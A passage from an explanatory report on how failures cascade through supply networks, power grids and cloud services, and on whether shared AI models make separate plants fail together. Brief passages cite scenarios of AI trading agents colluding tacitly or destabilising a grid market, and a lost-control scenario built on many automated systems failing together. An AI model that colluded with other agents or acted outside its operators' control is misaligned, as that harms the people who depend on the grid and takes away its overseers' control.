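A change that helps C can also raise α. If A and B could each replace 98% of the other's deliveries, C would lose only 1% of its output in a single failure, and α would rise to 50. C would still lose as much as before in a joint failure, so its experience of single failures would be an even worse guide to what a joint failure could do.

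### Pairs of firms in Ecuador

Fialkowski and colleagues looked for such pairs in Ecuador's 2015 tax records, which cover 86,385 firms and 3.4 million supply links. In the model, Ecuador has a critical core like Hungary's, but a far more dangerous one. If any one of the core's 64 firms stopped, the network's output would fall by more than 80%.

One of their examples is a smaller network of 1,075 firms around Ecuador's seafood processors. The largest cargo handler has a third of the cargo market, and if it fails alone, the network's output falls by 6.5%. If another handler with about 5% of the market fails alone, output falls by 0.2%. If both fail, output falls by 35%, more than five times the sum of their separate losses. Yet if the two largest cargo handlers fail together, output falls by only 6.7%, slightly less than the sum of their separate losses. The danger depends on which customers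 rely on the two firms as well as on how big the firms are.

In the full network, Fialkowski and colleagues first tested two million random pairs of failures. Only 0.14% had an α above 4, and most of those were unimportant because a tiny loss multiplied by 50 can still be tiny. None of the random pairs that cut national output by at least 1% had an α above 2. On average, joint effects raised the loss from a pair by 0.71%.

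Two million pairs are a small sample of the 3.7 billion possible ones, so the team also searched for dangerous pairs more efficiently. They set aside the 95 firms whose failure alone would cut output by more than 10%. Then they repeatedly drew 500 of the remaining firms at random and stopped them all at once. If the loss was at least three times the sum of the individual losses, they restored one firm at a time and kept as candidates those whose restoration reduced the loss by at least 10%.

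This works because a group of 500 firms contains 124,750 pairs, and one run tests them all. With 100,000 such groups, any given pair had about a 97% chance of appearing together at least once. The search found 28 pairs that each eliminated more than 90% of the network's output. That is about one in every 130 million possible pairs, which is too few to visibly affect the average.

The search was much less likely to catch larger combinations. By the same arithmetic, any given set of three firms had only about a 2% chance of appearing together in a group. The search found ten triples whose failure destroyed more than 90% of output, so there may be hundreds more, although there are also far more possible triples than pairs.

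### How replacement breaks down

The strongest pair is two firms that repair metal products. The output losses from each failing alone add up to 0.36%, but if both fail together, the loss is 94%, which gives an α of 257.

One of these firms has 94.3% of its industry's sales and the other has 2.4%. The small one supplies a member of the critical core. If only the small firm stops, its σ is 2.4/97.6, or about 2.5%, so the core firm replaces nearly everything it lost. If both stop, the remaining firms account for only 3.3% of the industry's normal sales. The small firm's σ rises to 2.4/3.3, or about 73%, and the core firm loses most of an essential input. Its failure then spreads through the economy. The large repair firm contributes by being unavailable as a replacement, so it doesn't need to do business with the core firm.

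Most firms have small market shares, so the harm from two failures is usually almost exactly the sum of the harm from each. Under the same formula, if two firms each have 1% of a market, the second failure raises the first firm's σ only from 1.01% to 1.02%. With 10% each, σ rises from 11% to 12.5%. With a third each, it rises from 50% to 100%, so customers who could have replaced half of their lost supply can replace none of it.

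The two firms don't have to be competitors. Of the 32 pairs whose joint failure cut output by more than half, 17 were in different industries. In one case, a maker of steam generators and a large soft-drink company fail together. Without the steam generators, a smaller drinks firm that supplies the critical core has to stop. Its customer in the core could normally turn to other drinks companies, but the largest of them has stopped as well. A regulator who looked only for pairs of large competitors would miss cases like this.

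### How far to trust these numbers

The 80% figure for a single firm is suspect. If each of the 64 core firms had a 1% chance per year of a long stoppage, Ecuador would lose most of its output about twice every three years. Nothing like that has happened. Either these firms are extraordinarily reliable or, more plausibly, the economy adjusts to stoppages in ways the model leaves out.

The data don't include inventories, and the steps in the calculation have no fixed length, so the model can't distinguish a two-day stoppage from a two-month one. This is a particular problem for the pair with the highest α, because a factory can often run for weeks without having its metal parts repaired, and it might use its own staff or a firm from another trade for urgent repairs. Fialkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the largest cascades might take months to unfold, in which case their results are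 an upper bound.

Differences in method may also explain part of the gap between Hungary and Ecuador. Hungary's tax data covered only about three quarters of what firms spent on materials, partly because they left out imports. Diem and colleagues scaled down the effect of each supplier to allow for this, and warn that the ESRI would otherwise be much too high. The equations for Ecuador include no such correction, although the data also leave out foreign trade. Diem and colleagues recommend using the ESRI to rank firms by importance, "not as a precise forecast" of lost output.

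Firms in the model can't form new trading relationships, but real firms do so constantly. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2025) found that 55% of the supply links in Hungary in one year had disappeared by the next. But a firm that can easily change its office cleaner may be unable to change its chip supplier. The links with the highest sales were much more stable, with a 98.8% chance of surviving each month, or about 87% over a year. The links that matter most in a cascade may therefore be among the hardest to replace.

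The model also leaves out prices. When an input becomes scarce, a critical firm can outbid less important users and keep running. The model instead divides the shortage in proportion to normal purchases, so it may predict shutdowns at firms that would in practice have paid whatever was necessary to get the input.

### The German gas test

Russia's cut-off of gas to Germany in the summer of 2022 tested the assumption that essential inputs are irreplaceable. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) studied the effects. Germany had imported 55% of its gas from Russia, and studies funded by trade unions and business associations had forecast that a cut-off would reduce output by 6–12%. Many feared that the damage would cascade from chemical plants to the rest of industry.

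Germany's economy shrank by 0.4% and then 0.1% in the two winter quarters. Output of energy-intensive products such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Firms imported gas-intensive products instead of making them, and Germany bought gas from other countries. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of substantial cascades. They had predicted a loss of 1–3%, so they were partly judging their own forecast, but the more dramatic forecasts were clearly wrong.

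Their explanation is that even a little flexibility greatly reduces the loss of output. If firms can't replace gas at all, a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in that case. At an elasticity of 0.05, the same cut reduces output by 2.7%.

But this flexibility runs out. With g as the share of normal gas supplies still available, a standard formula for an elasticity of 0.05 is

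output = (0.01 × g^(−19) + 0.99)^(−1/19)

where 0.01 is the share of gas in total costs, a value that reproduces the 2.7%. If two suppliers fail and each provided 20% of the gas, g falls to 0.6 and output drops by about 24%. The two losses taken separately add up to only 5.4%, so α is more than 4. The rigid model, in which output falls one for one with gas, would give an α of exactly 1. More realistic assumptions can therefore make single failures much less harmful without removing the danger of joint ones.

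Gas is also easier to replace than many chips, because gas from one supplier works much like gas from another. The American factories that lost Japanese parts after the 2011 earthquake found almost no substitutes for months. The German case is strong evidence against predictions of national collapse, but weaker evidence about how a firm would fare without the one particular processor it needs.

### Comparisons with other data

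Fialkowski and colleagues don't compare their pairs with any real joint failure. They repeated the search with Ecuador's data for 2010 and found a similar number of dangerous combinations, but only three of the pairs appeared in both years. The general pattern seems stable, but a government that listed dangerous pairs would have to keep updating the list.

Other models of this kind have had mixed success with real disasters. Devetak and Klimek cite a simulation in which the indirect effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake reduced the country's output by 2.3%. The estimate described earlier, based on sales records, was a 0.47 percentage point reduction in growth. The simulation's figure is about five times as large, though the two measure somewhat different things.

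Incomplete data can bias the results in either direction. In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) used public statistics to generate artificial networks for six countries, including one with 6.46 million American firms. They found that leaving out small firms or minor suppliers can exaggerate the risk from the most critical firms by a factor of ten or more. The Hungarian data left out small transactions, so 23% may be too high even for Hungary.

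However, Inoue and Todo (2024), in *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products*, found that shocks spread further when they modelled individual Japanese factories and products instead of whole firms and industries. Industry codes can hide a lack of substitutes. For example, a memory chip maker and a sensor maker may both count as makers of electronic components, so if the memory chip maker stops, the ESRI formula treats the sensor maker as a possible replacement.

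The basic mechanism is better supported than the numbers. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) used a different model and data covering most Japanese firms, and also found that the network's resilience comes from firms' ability to replace suppliers. In its simulations, damage spread faster when it was concentrated in a few firms than when the same total damage was distributed across many.

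### From Ecuador to chipmaking

Ecuador's main exports in 2015 were oil, bananas and seafood, so we can't tell from its dangerous pairs which chip plants matter most. Even a chip-making country's tax records would be of limited use, because they would miss most of a chip's supply chain. A processor may be designed in the United States, made in Taiwan on Dutch and Japanese machines, and packaged somewhere else.

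Researchers are only beginning to map the industry across borders. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, used a language model to extract business relationships from the websites of semiconductor companies. They linked more than 1,300 firms and found that the number of links fell by 9% during the 2022 chip shortage. But when they checked the supply links between firms that were also in a commercial database, the database contained only 22% of them. A list of relationships also leaves out how much each customer buys and whether it could manage without the product. Nobody can yet calculate α for pairs of chip plants with any confidence.

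The formula for σ still gives a rough idea of where to look for large joint effects. Renesas had nearly a third of the market for car microcontrollers, so by the model's rule, its customers could have replaced about half of the supply they lost in the 2021 fire. If a competitor of the same size had also stopped, neither company's customers could have replaced any of their lost supply, and the total loss would have been about twice the sum of the two separate losses. Many chip markets have only a few suppliers, so large joint effects are probably more common there than among random firms in Ecuador.

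For the most specialized products, α might be lower. If only one company makes a certain machine or chemical, its failure is already a disaster, and a second failure elsewhere may add little. Surprising combinations are more likely in markets with two or three suppliers, where nobody has worried about one failing because the others have been good enough backups.

### Random failures and shared ones

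These results support the view that AI-driven faults will stay isolated, as long as they are unrelated. If two random firms in the Ecuadorian model fail in the same month, the chance that they form one of the 28 worst pairs is about one in 130 million. Even when Fialkowski and colleagues stopped 500 random firms at once, the total loss was at least three times the sum of the losses each failure would cause alone in only 130 of 100,000 attempts.

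But failures with a common cause don't occur at random. Plants that share a faulty software update may well belong to direct competitors, which customers count on to replace one another. How often shared AI would cause such failures is a separate question, but if it did, the damage from an average pair of failures would be a poor guide to the damage from these.

Diem and colleagues suggest that a high-risk firm should have at least one backup supplier for every critical product it buys. A backup helps if one supplier fails, but to guard against both failing together, the firm also has to find out what they have in common, including their location, their own suppliers and the software that runs their plants. Few companies know this much even about their main supplier, and competing suppliers have good reasons to keep this information from one another.

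## How do failures spread through power grids and cloud services?

A power grid can collapse within a minute of its first fault, and a cloud service can stop working just as quickly, because neither has much of a buffer. A carmaker can build cars for weeks from stored chips, but generators have to produce electricity at almost the moment people use it, and a program that requests data from another program usually waits only seconds for a response. Recovery is far slower, and took more than 14 hours after each of two well-documented failures in 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In both cases, automatic equipment that normally prevents outages helped to spread the fault. Neither official account lists AI as a cause.

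### From one line to a blackout

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the heavy spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. The energy stored in their rotation is the grid's buffer. Let H be the number of seconds for which that energy could replace the generators' full output. If the grid suddenly loses a share s of its supply, the frequency at first falls by

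50 × s/(2H) hertz per second.

If a grid's inertia constant (H) is 3 seconds and it loses 10% of its supply, the frequency drops by about 0.83 hertz per second. Unless other generators respond, it falls from 50 to 49 hertz in 1.2 seconds, and European grids then start to cut off some customers automatically. This load shedding is meant to keep the rest of the grid running. If it doesn't stop the decline, the remaining generators eventually disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

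Power lines can fail in sequence. Suppose three identical lines carry 60 megawatts each and can safely carry 80. If one trips (disconnects automatically), the other two have to carry 90 each. Protection devices then disconnect one of them, leaving the last line to carry all 180. If each line could safely carry 100, the first failure would cause no others. Grid operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of any one line. They have to watch a wide area, because power reroutes along every available path. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles from the first, according to Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*.

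Protection devices usually stop a fault where it starts. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) covers 19 years of line outages in the north-western United States and 12 years in and around New York. It groups connected lines that failed within the same minute, and 93% of the about 19,200 groups had only one line.

Larger groups are rare, but less rare than the drop from one line to two might suggest. In the curve that Dobson and colleagues fitted, a group of two lines is about 6% as likely as a single line, and a group of eight is about 6% as likely as a group of four. At the north-western utility's rate of 623 groups a year, eight lines would fail together about once every nine years. If each additional line instead reduced the likelihood to 6% of its previous value, eight lines would fail together less than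 once in half a million years.

Power lines also fail in pairs far more often than they would by chance. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* covers 14 years of records, in which 8.4% of cascades began with two outages at nearly the same time. If lines failed independently, the figure would be at most 0.2%. More than half of the pairs were neighbouring lines that met at one substation, where a single fault can disconnect both. Each outage led to an average of 0.55 more in cascades with bad weather and 0.13 more in cascades without it, though the first figure probably includes some common-cause failures.

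### Why there is no typical blackout

Most things that people measure have a typical size, but blackouts do not. Their sizes have a heavy tail, which for large blackouts often follows a rule of the form

chance that a blackout exceeds size x ≈ C/x^α

where C is a constant and α sets how quickly large blackouts become rare. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, so large and small ones do about the same total damage. If α is below 1, the largest do the most. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* puts α at 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts.

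In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) estimated α for the cost of outages at five US utilities at between 0.73 and 1.47. At one utility α was 0.75, so an event ten times as costly was only 5.6 times as rare. With no upper limit on cost, an α of 1 or less implies an infinite average cost, which is impossible, so they also capped the cost at that of a month-long total blackout.

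Even with the cap, the average cost is hard to measure. The utility with an α of 0.75 had 384 large events in 11 years, but the standard error of their average cost was about as large as the average. Reducing the error to 10% of the average would take about 1,200 years of similar records, or about 460 if the costs followed a different curve that Ahmad and Dobson also tried. If a grid operator handed control to an AI system and average outage costs fell for five years, that would be very weak evidence about the risk of a huge blackout.

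The rule is uncertain at the extremes. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) finds that it does not fit the whole range of European data. Extending it to blackouts larger than any on record is even riskier, though *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) argues that this is better than ignoring them.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the heavy tail, and the answer affects which measures would help prevent huge blackouts. Some attribute it to grids' tendency to operate close to the load at which the propagation ratio, R, reaches 1. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) proposes a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. On this account, a blackout is huge when the part of the grid that breaks away contains a huge city.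 The paper reports similar values of α for American cities and American blackouts.

If Nesti and colleagues are right, running the grid more cautiously would help only modestly. In their formula, lowering the load on lines from 90% to 70% of the emergency limit makes a blackout of any given large size about 30% less likely, if the grid still breaks in the same places. They suggest spending more on local generators and storage, so that customers can ride out a blackout. Their simulations of the German grid support part of the theory, since at least 90% of the blackouts involved only one break in the network. But that grid was too small to reproduce the heavy tail, and two similar values of α do not prove that one causes the other.

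### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. That morning, Spain was short of both kinds of voltage control. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and operators had to switch the reactors by hand.

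Shortly after noon, power flows across the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, but these measures also raised the voltage. Minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pulled the voltage down, the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Some large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and so absorbed less reactive power.

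| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, cutting off 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection devices disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
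| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops and the system collapses |

In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, every plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Devices meant to protect equipment from high voltage disconnected the plants, but some acted too early. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts when the first transformer tripped. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts. The panel found that some plants had set their thresholds below the required level or had left out the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

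Load shedding worked as designed in both Spain and Portugal, but it was designed for a shortage of power. It does little to lower high voltage and can raise it further by taking load off the lines. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but that more spinning generators, and so a larger H, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid.

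Protection devices also contained the blackout by disconnecting the lines to France. Apart from a small area near the border, the rest of Europe was barely affected. Whether such a device spreads a failure or stops it seems to depend mostly on its settings and location.

The system collapsed 27 seconds after the first trip, but Spain's transmission grid took about 2,000 times as long to restore. The first line from France was working again after 11 minutes, but Portugal's transmission grid wasn't restored until 00:22 the next morning, and Spain's until about 04:00 (ENTSO-E, 2025). Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

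### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to conventional automation. An AI agent did play a part in a smaller interruption to Cost Explorer two months later.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor replaced that list with its old one. The second Enactor then ran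 a routine clean-up and deleted the old list because it was many versions out of date. That list was now in use, so deleting it left DynamoDB's address blank.

AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one. But this redundancy also made the fault possible, since the fault could occur only when two Enactors were working at the same time. The automation couldn't repair the blank entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours.

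Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Those already running kept working. But the software that manages EC2's physical machines has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and it needed the DynamoDB database to do so. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the machines' registrations gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on an unregistered machine.

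When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to register all the machines again at once. For example, if it can handle 1,000 registrations a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes, a queue of 5,000 clears in five minutes. But in a queue of 50,000, most attempts expire before their turn and have to start again, so the manager can spend nearly all its time on attempts that have already expired. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually cleared the queues by limiting new requests and restarting parts of the manager.

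By 5:28 a.m. EC2 could start new servers again, but a backlog of network settings left many without a connection. Another automatic system, which checks server health, began removing them from service and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checks, and the software then took healthy capacity out of service too. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic response.

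Most of the harm stayed in one region, but some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half. This affected customers worldwide because a defect made every region rely on a login function in Virginia. Few of those customers probably knew they depended on it. Afterwards AWS turned off its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw in that system.

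### Two networks that need each other

Phone and data networks need electricity, and grid operators need those networks to monitor and control the grid. In theory, a failure could pass back and forth between the two and grow each time. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents an influential model of this process.

The model starts with two random networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. The model removes some stations at random. Their partner computers then fail, along with any computers this cuts off. The stations paired with the cut-off computers fail next, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

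Let p be the share of stations that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per station or computer, and m the share still working at the end. For a single network,

m = p(1 − e^(−km))

and for two interdependent ones,

m = p(1 − e^(−km))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a station still has a link to the main part of the network. The second formula squares it because each pair must stay connected in both networks. With an average of four links per station, a single network's connected core shrinks gradually and disappears when 75% of its stations have failed. Two interdependent networks collapse when only about 39% have failed. Their collapse is sudden, with about 31% of the stations still working just before the threshold and almost none just after it.

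Korkali and colleagues object that real links are weaker than those in the model. A control computer with a battery doesn't fail the moment the power does, and a power station usually keeps running when it loses its data connection. The model also leaves out operators' use of the links to spot overloaded lines and reduce the load before the lines trip.

Korkali and colleagues tested how connecting a power grid to a communication network affects blackouts by simulating random failures of 5% of the substations in a model of the Polish grid. Connecting more of the grid to the network made blackouts smaller in two versions of the model, one where the communication equipment had perfect backup power and one where it became more likely to fail as the local grid lost load. More connections did harm only in a third version, where losing a communication link immediately shut down the local generators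 and customers.

Both results come from simplified models, and the Iberian blackout fits the milder one better. The grid collapsed before a loss of communications could have contributed much. But Power Magazine reports that voice systems then failed at some generators and local network companies, and that this slowed the restoration. The grid's dependence on communications mattered most in the hours after the collapse, when backup supplies could run out.

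### From the Texas grid to a chip plant

A fab depends on the grid much more than the grid depends on it. It needs a steady supply of power, purified water and gases such as nitrogen, and the plants that provide the water and gases also need power. A large fab can draw more than 100 megawatts, so backup generators typically run only the safety systems and the most sensitive equipment. Even a short interruption can be expensive. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a memory-chip site in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month.

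The February 2021 winter storm in Texas shows how a grid failure can reach a fab. In the early hours of 15 February, as power stations and gas wells froze, the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators could have begun to disconnect automatically, possibly blacking out most of the state. Operators prevented this by ordering local utilities to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by as much as 20,000 megawatts.

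The next day, Austin's utility told its largest industrial customers to shut down, including Samsung's fab. Samsung had some warning, so its staff had time to protect tools and unfinished wafers. The ordered power cuts across Texas lasted about 70 hours, but the fab did not return to normal until around the end of March. Samsung put the damage at about 71,000 wafers, worth 300–400 billion won (roughly $270–360 million).

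Shutting down the fab was part of the effort to save the grid. Load shedding protects a grid by cutting power to some customers, and a customer that takes weeks to restart suffers far more than one whose lights go out for an evening. A utility that considers only megawatts when choosing whom to cut off will miss this difference. In Texas, some of the power cuts also hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which deepened the shortage, although freezing did more harm. This was a feedback loop like the one in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. Samsung's shutdown created no such loop, because the Texas grid didn't need its chips to recover that week.

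### What AI operation would change

Speed is the most obvious advantage of AI. In Spain, the operators had less than 90 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the collapse, too little time to switch on the remaining reactors by hand. An AI system would have had to act without them, because advice would also have come too late. But the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, which a simple voltage-triggered switch could provide, so this task hardly needs AI.

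AI might have helped more by forecasting problems. The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the blackout. A generating unit in Andalusia was out of service, and after a security check that morning the grid operator decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. A better forecast could have changed that decision, and a person would have had plenty of time to review it.

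The AWS outage is a reason to be cautious about fast automation. Software deleted a working address in moments and later removed healthy servers because it wrongly classified them as unhealthy. Engineers made progress in the recovery partly by slowing or turning off automated functions, which they could do because they still understood the system well enough to run it without them.

Several AI systems could also react to one another. Suppose a grid is short of 100 megawatts, and n AI agents controlling batteries all notice at the same moment. If each one corrects a share g of the shortage without knowing about the others, each round multiplies the error by

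1 − ng

With three agents and g = 0.4, the multiplier is −0.2 and the error soon disappears. With five it is −1, so the grid keeps swinging between a shortage and a surplus of 100 megawatts. With six it is −1.4 and the swings grow. A run-to-run controller that overcorrects an etching tool causes the same instability, but here each agent's behavior is sensible on its own. Grid engineers avoid this among conventional generators by agreeing in advance how much each one should respond. Agents that learn their own strategies, or that belong to competing companies, might not keep to such an agreement.

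Nobody has yet documented a blackout that began with an AI-driven failure. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a smart-grid scenario in which trading agents follow one another's moves, collude tacitly or make the market chaotic. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that shared models and synchronized automation can spread failures along paths that a map of physical connections doesn't show. Both papers describe possible mechanisms without estimating how often they occur. In the closest observed case, which involved simpler controllers, investigators traced one of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout to unstable power converters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid.

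There is better evidence that large data centres can endanger a grid simply as customers. On 10 July 2024, a faulty power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres disconnected themselves and switched to their own backup power, and the grid suddenly lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Many data centres have protection that counts voltage dips and, after three within a minute, keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Because so many sites used similar settings to protect their own computers, they disconnected together.

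The grid coped easily with the change in frequency because it serves most of the eastern United States and Canada. The voltage rose too, as it did in Spain, and operators had to switch equipment to bring it down. In a grid the size of Ireland's, 1,500 megawatts would be about a quarter of peak demand. Even if AI never controls a grid, it is making such losses larger by increasing the size and number of data centres. Operators also have to bring the demand back gradually, because 1,500 megawatts returning at once would have the same effect as losing a large power station.

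## Would shared AI make separate sites fail together?

Two sites that share an AI system could fail together even if they have no other connection. This is probably the main way AI could turn isolated failures into systemic ones. Separate engineering teams at ten plants seldom make the same mistake in the same month, but ten copies of one program might. Tests show that AI models, including ones from different companies, make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. These tests don't cover working chip plants, though, and chip plants introduce new software slowly enough to catch many shared faults before they reach every site.

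When many operators rely on the same model, vendor or software, they form a monoculture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of general-purpose models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can reach all of them. Christiano's scenario of lost control also depends on many automated systems failing together.

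### What separate sites can share

Operators don't always know when they rely on the same AI model as other sites. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical supply chain, in which a developer trains a model, one or more other companies adapt it for a particular use, usually on a cloud provider's computers, and the customer runs the result. The customer knows best how it will use the AI, but may not know about weaknesses the developer has found. Two fabs could therefore buy scheduling software from rival vendors without realising that both products use the same model.

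Different models can also have a lot in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar training methods. It warns that several AI agents with the same misconception can produce a consensus that looks reliable.

| What the sites share | Example of a shared fault | When the sites fail |
|---|---|---|
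| Base model | Misreads a rare sensor pattern | When each site meets that pattern |
| Training data | Has no examples of an unusual kind of wear | When each site's tools wear in that way |
| Vendor software | Converts a unit wrongly | When each site uses that function |
| Update channel | Delivers a bad file to every customer | Within hours of one another |
| Cloud host | Goes offline | Within minutes of one another |

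A flaw in a shared base model, training data or vendor software may cause failures at different sites months apart, which gives the first site time to warn the others. But it can also affect many sites at once if they face the same conditions, such as a cold snap that brings unusual weather to every grid forecaster in a region. Failures that start at different times can also overlap. If each one closes a plant for eight weeks, customers lose both suppliers for a while whenever the second closure starts within eight weeks of the first.

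### How much a small shared cause matters

Suppose each of two sites has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in a million, or about once every 2,700 years. Now suppose that some of the failures have a common cause that always stops both sites. If p is each site's chance of failing and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause,

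chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, both sites fail on about 51 days in a million, or once every 54 years. The common cause accounts for 50 of those days and coincidence for the other one.

Adding sites does little to reduce the risk of all of them failing together if they share a cause of failure. Ten unrelated sites would almost never all fail on the same day, but a cause that all ten share would still stop them on 50 days in a million. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using a mathematical model of AI agents that share one underlying model. In their model, sharing keeps the risk to the whole group above a minimum level, however many agents join. The researchers, who work for the Federal Reserve, stress that their numbers are only illustrative.

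Layers of protection at a single site can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

Failure records would give little warning of a shared cause. In the two-site example, the average is two failures per thousand days whether β is zero or 5%, so a regulator who counted only the number of failures would see no difference. Joint failures would reveal the shared cause, but the first might not occur for decades. The 5% is only an example, because nobody knows β for plants that share AI.

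### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among another 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

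Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because both people and AI models pick some wrong answers more often than others.

We also can't infer how often every model is wrong at once from how often models agree on wrong answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to the failures of pairs predicted only 2.3%, so testing two models at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail. But with only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error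 in the answer key would also look like a mistake that every model shared.

Programs written separately by AI agents can fail on the same inputs, as programs written by people do. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 of their programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been unrelated.

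Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages the experiment used.

These results can be put in terms of the two sites. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

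chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For rare failures, ρ plays almost the same role as β. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. If the same correlation held between two sites that each fail on one day in a thousand, both would fail on about 250 days in a million.

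That figure is probably too high for most plants. The models in these tests all received the same questions, while two fabs have different tools, products and sensor readings. A model's weakness can't stop both fabs at once unless both encounter the conditions that expose it.

### Tests closer to industry

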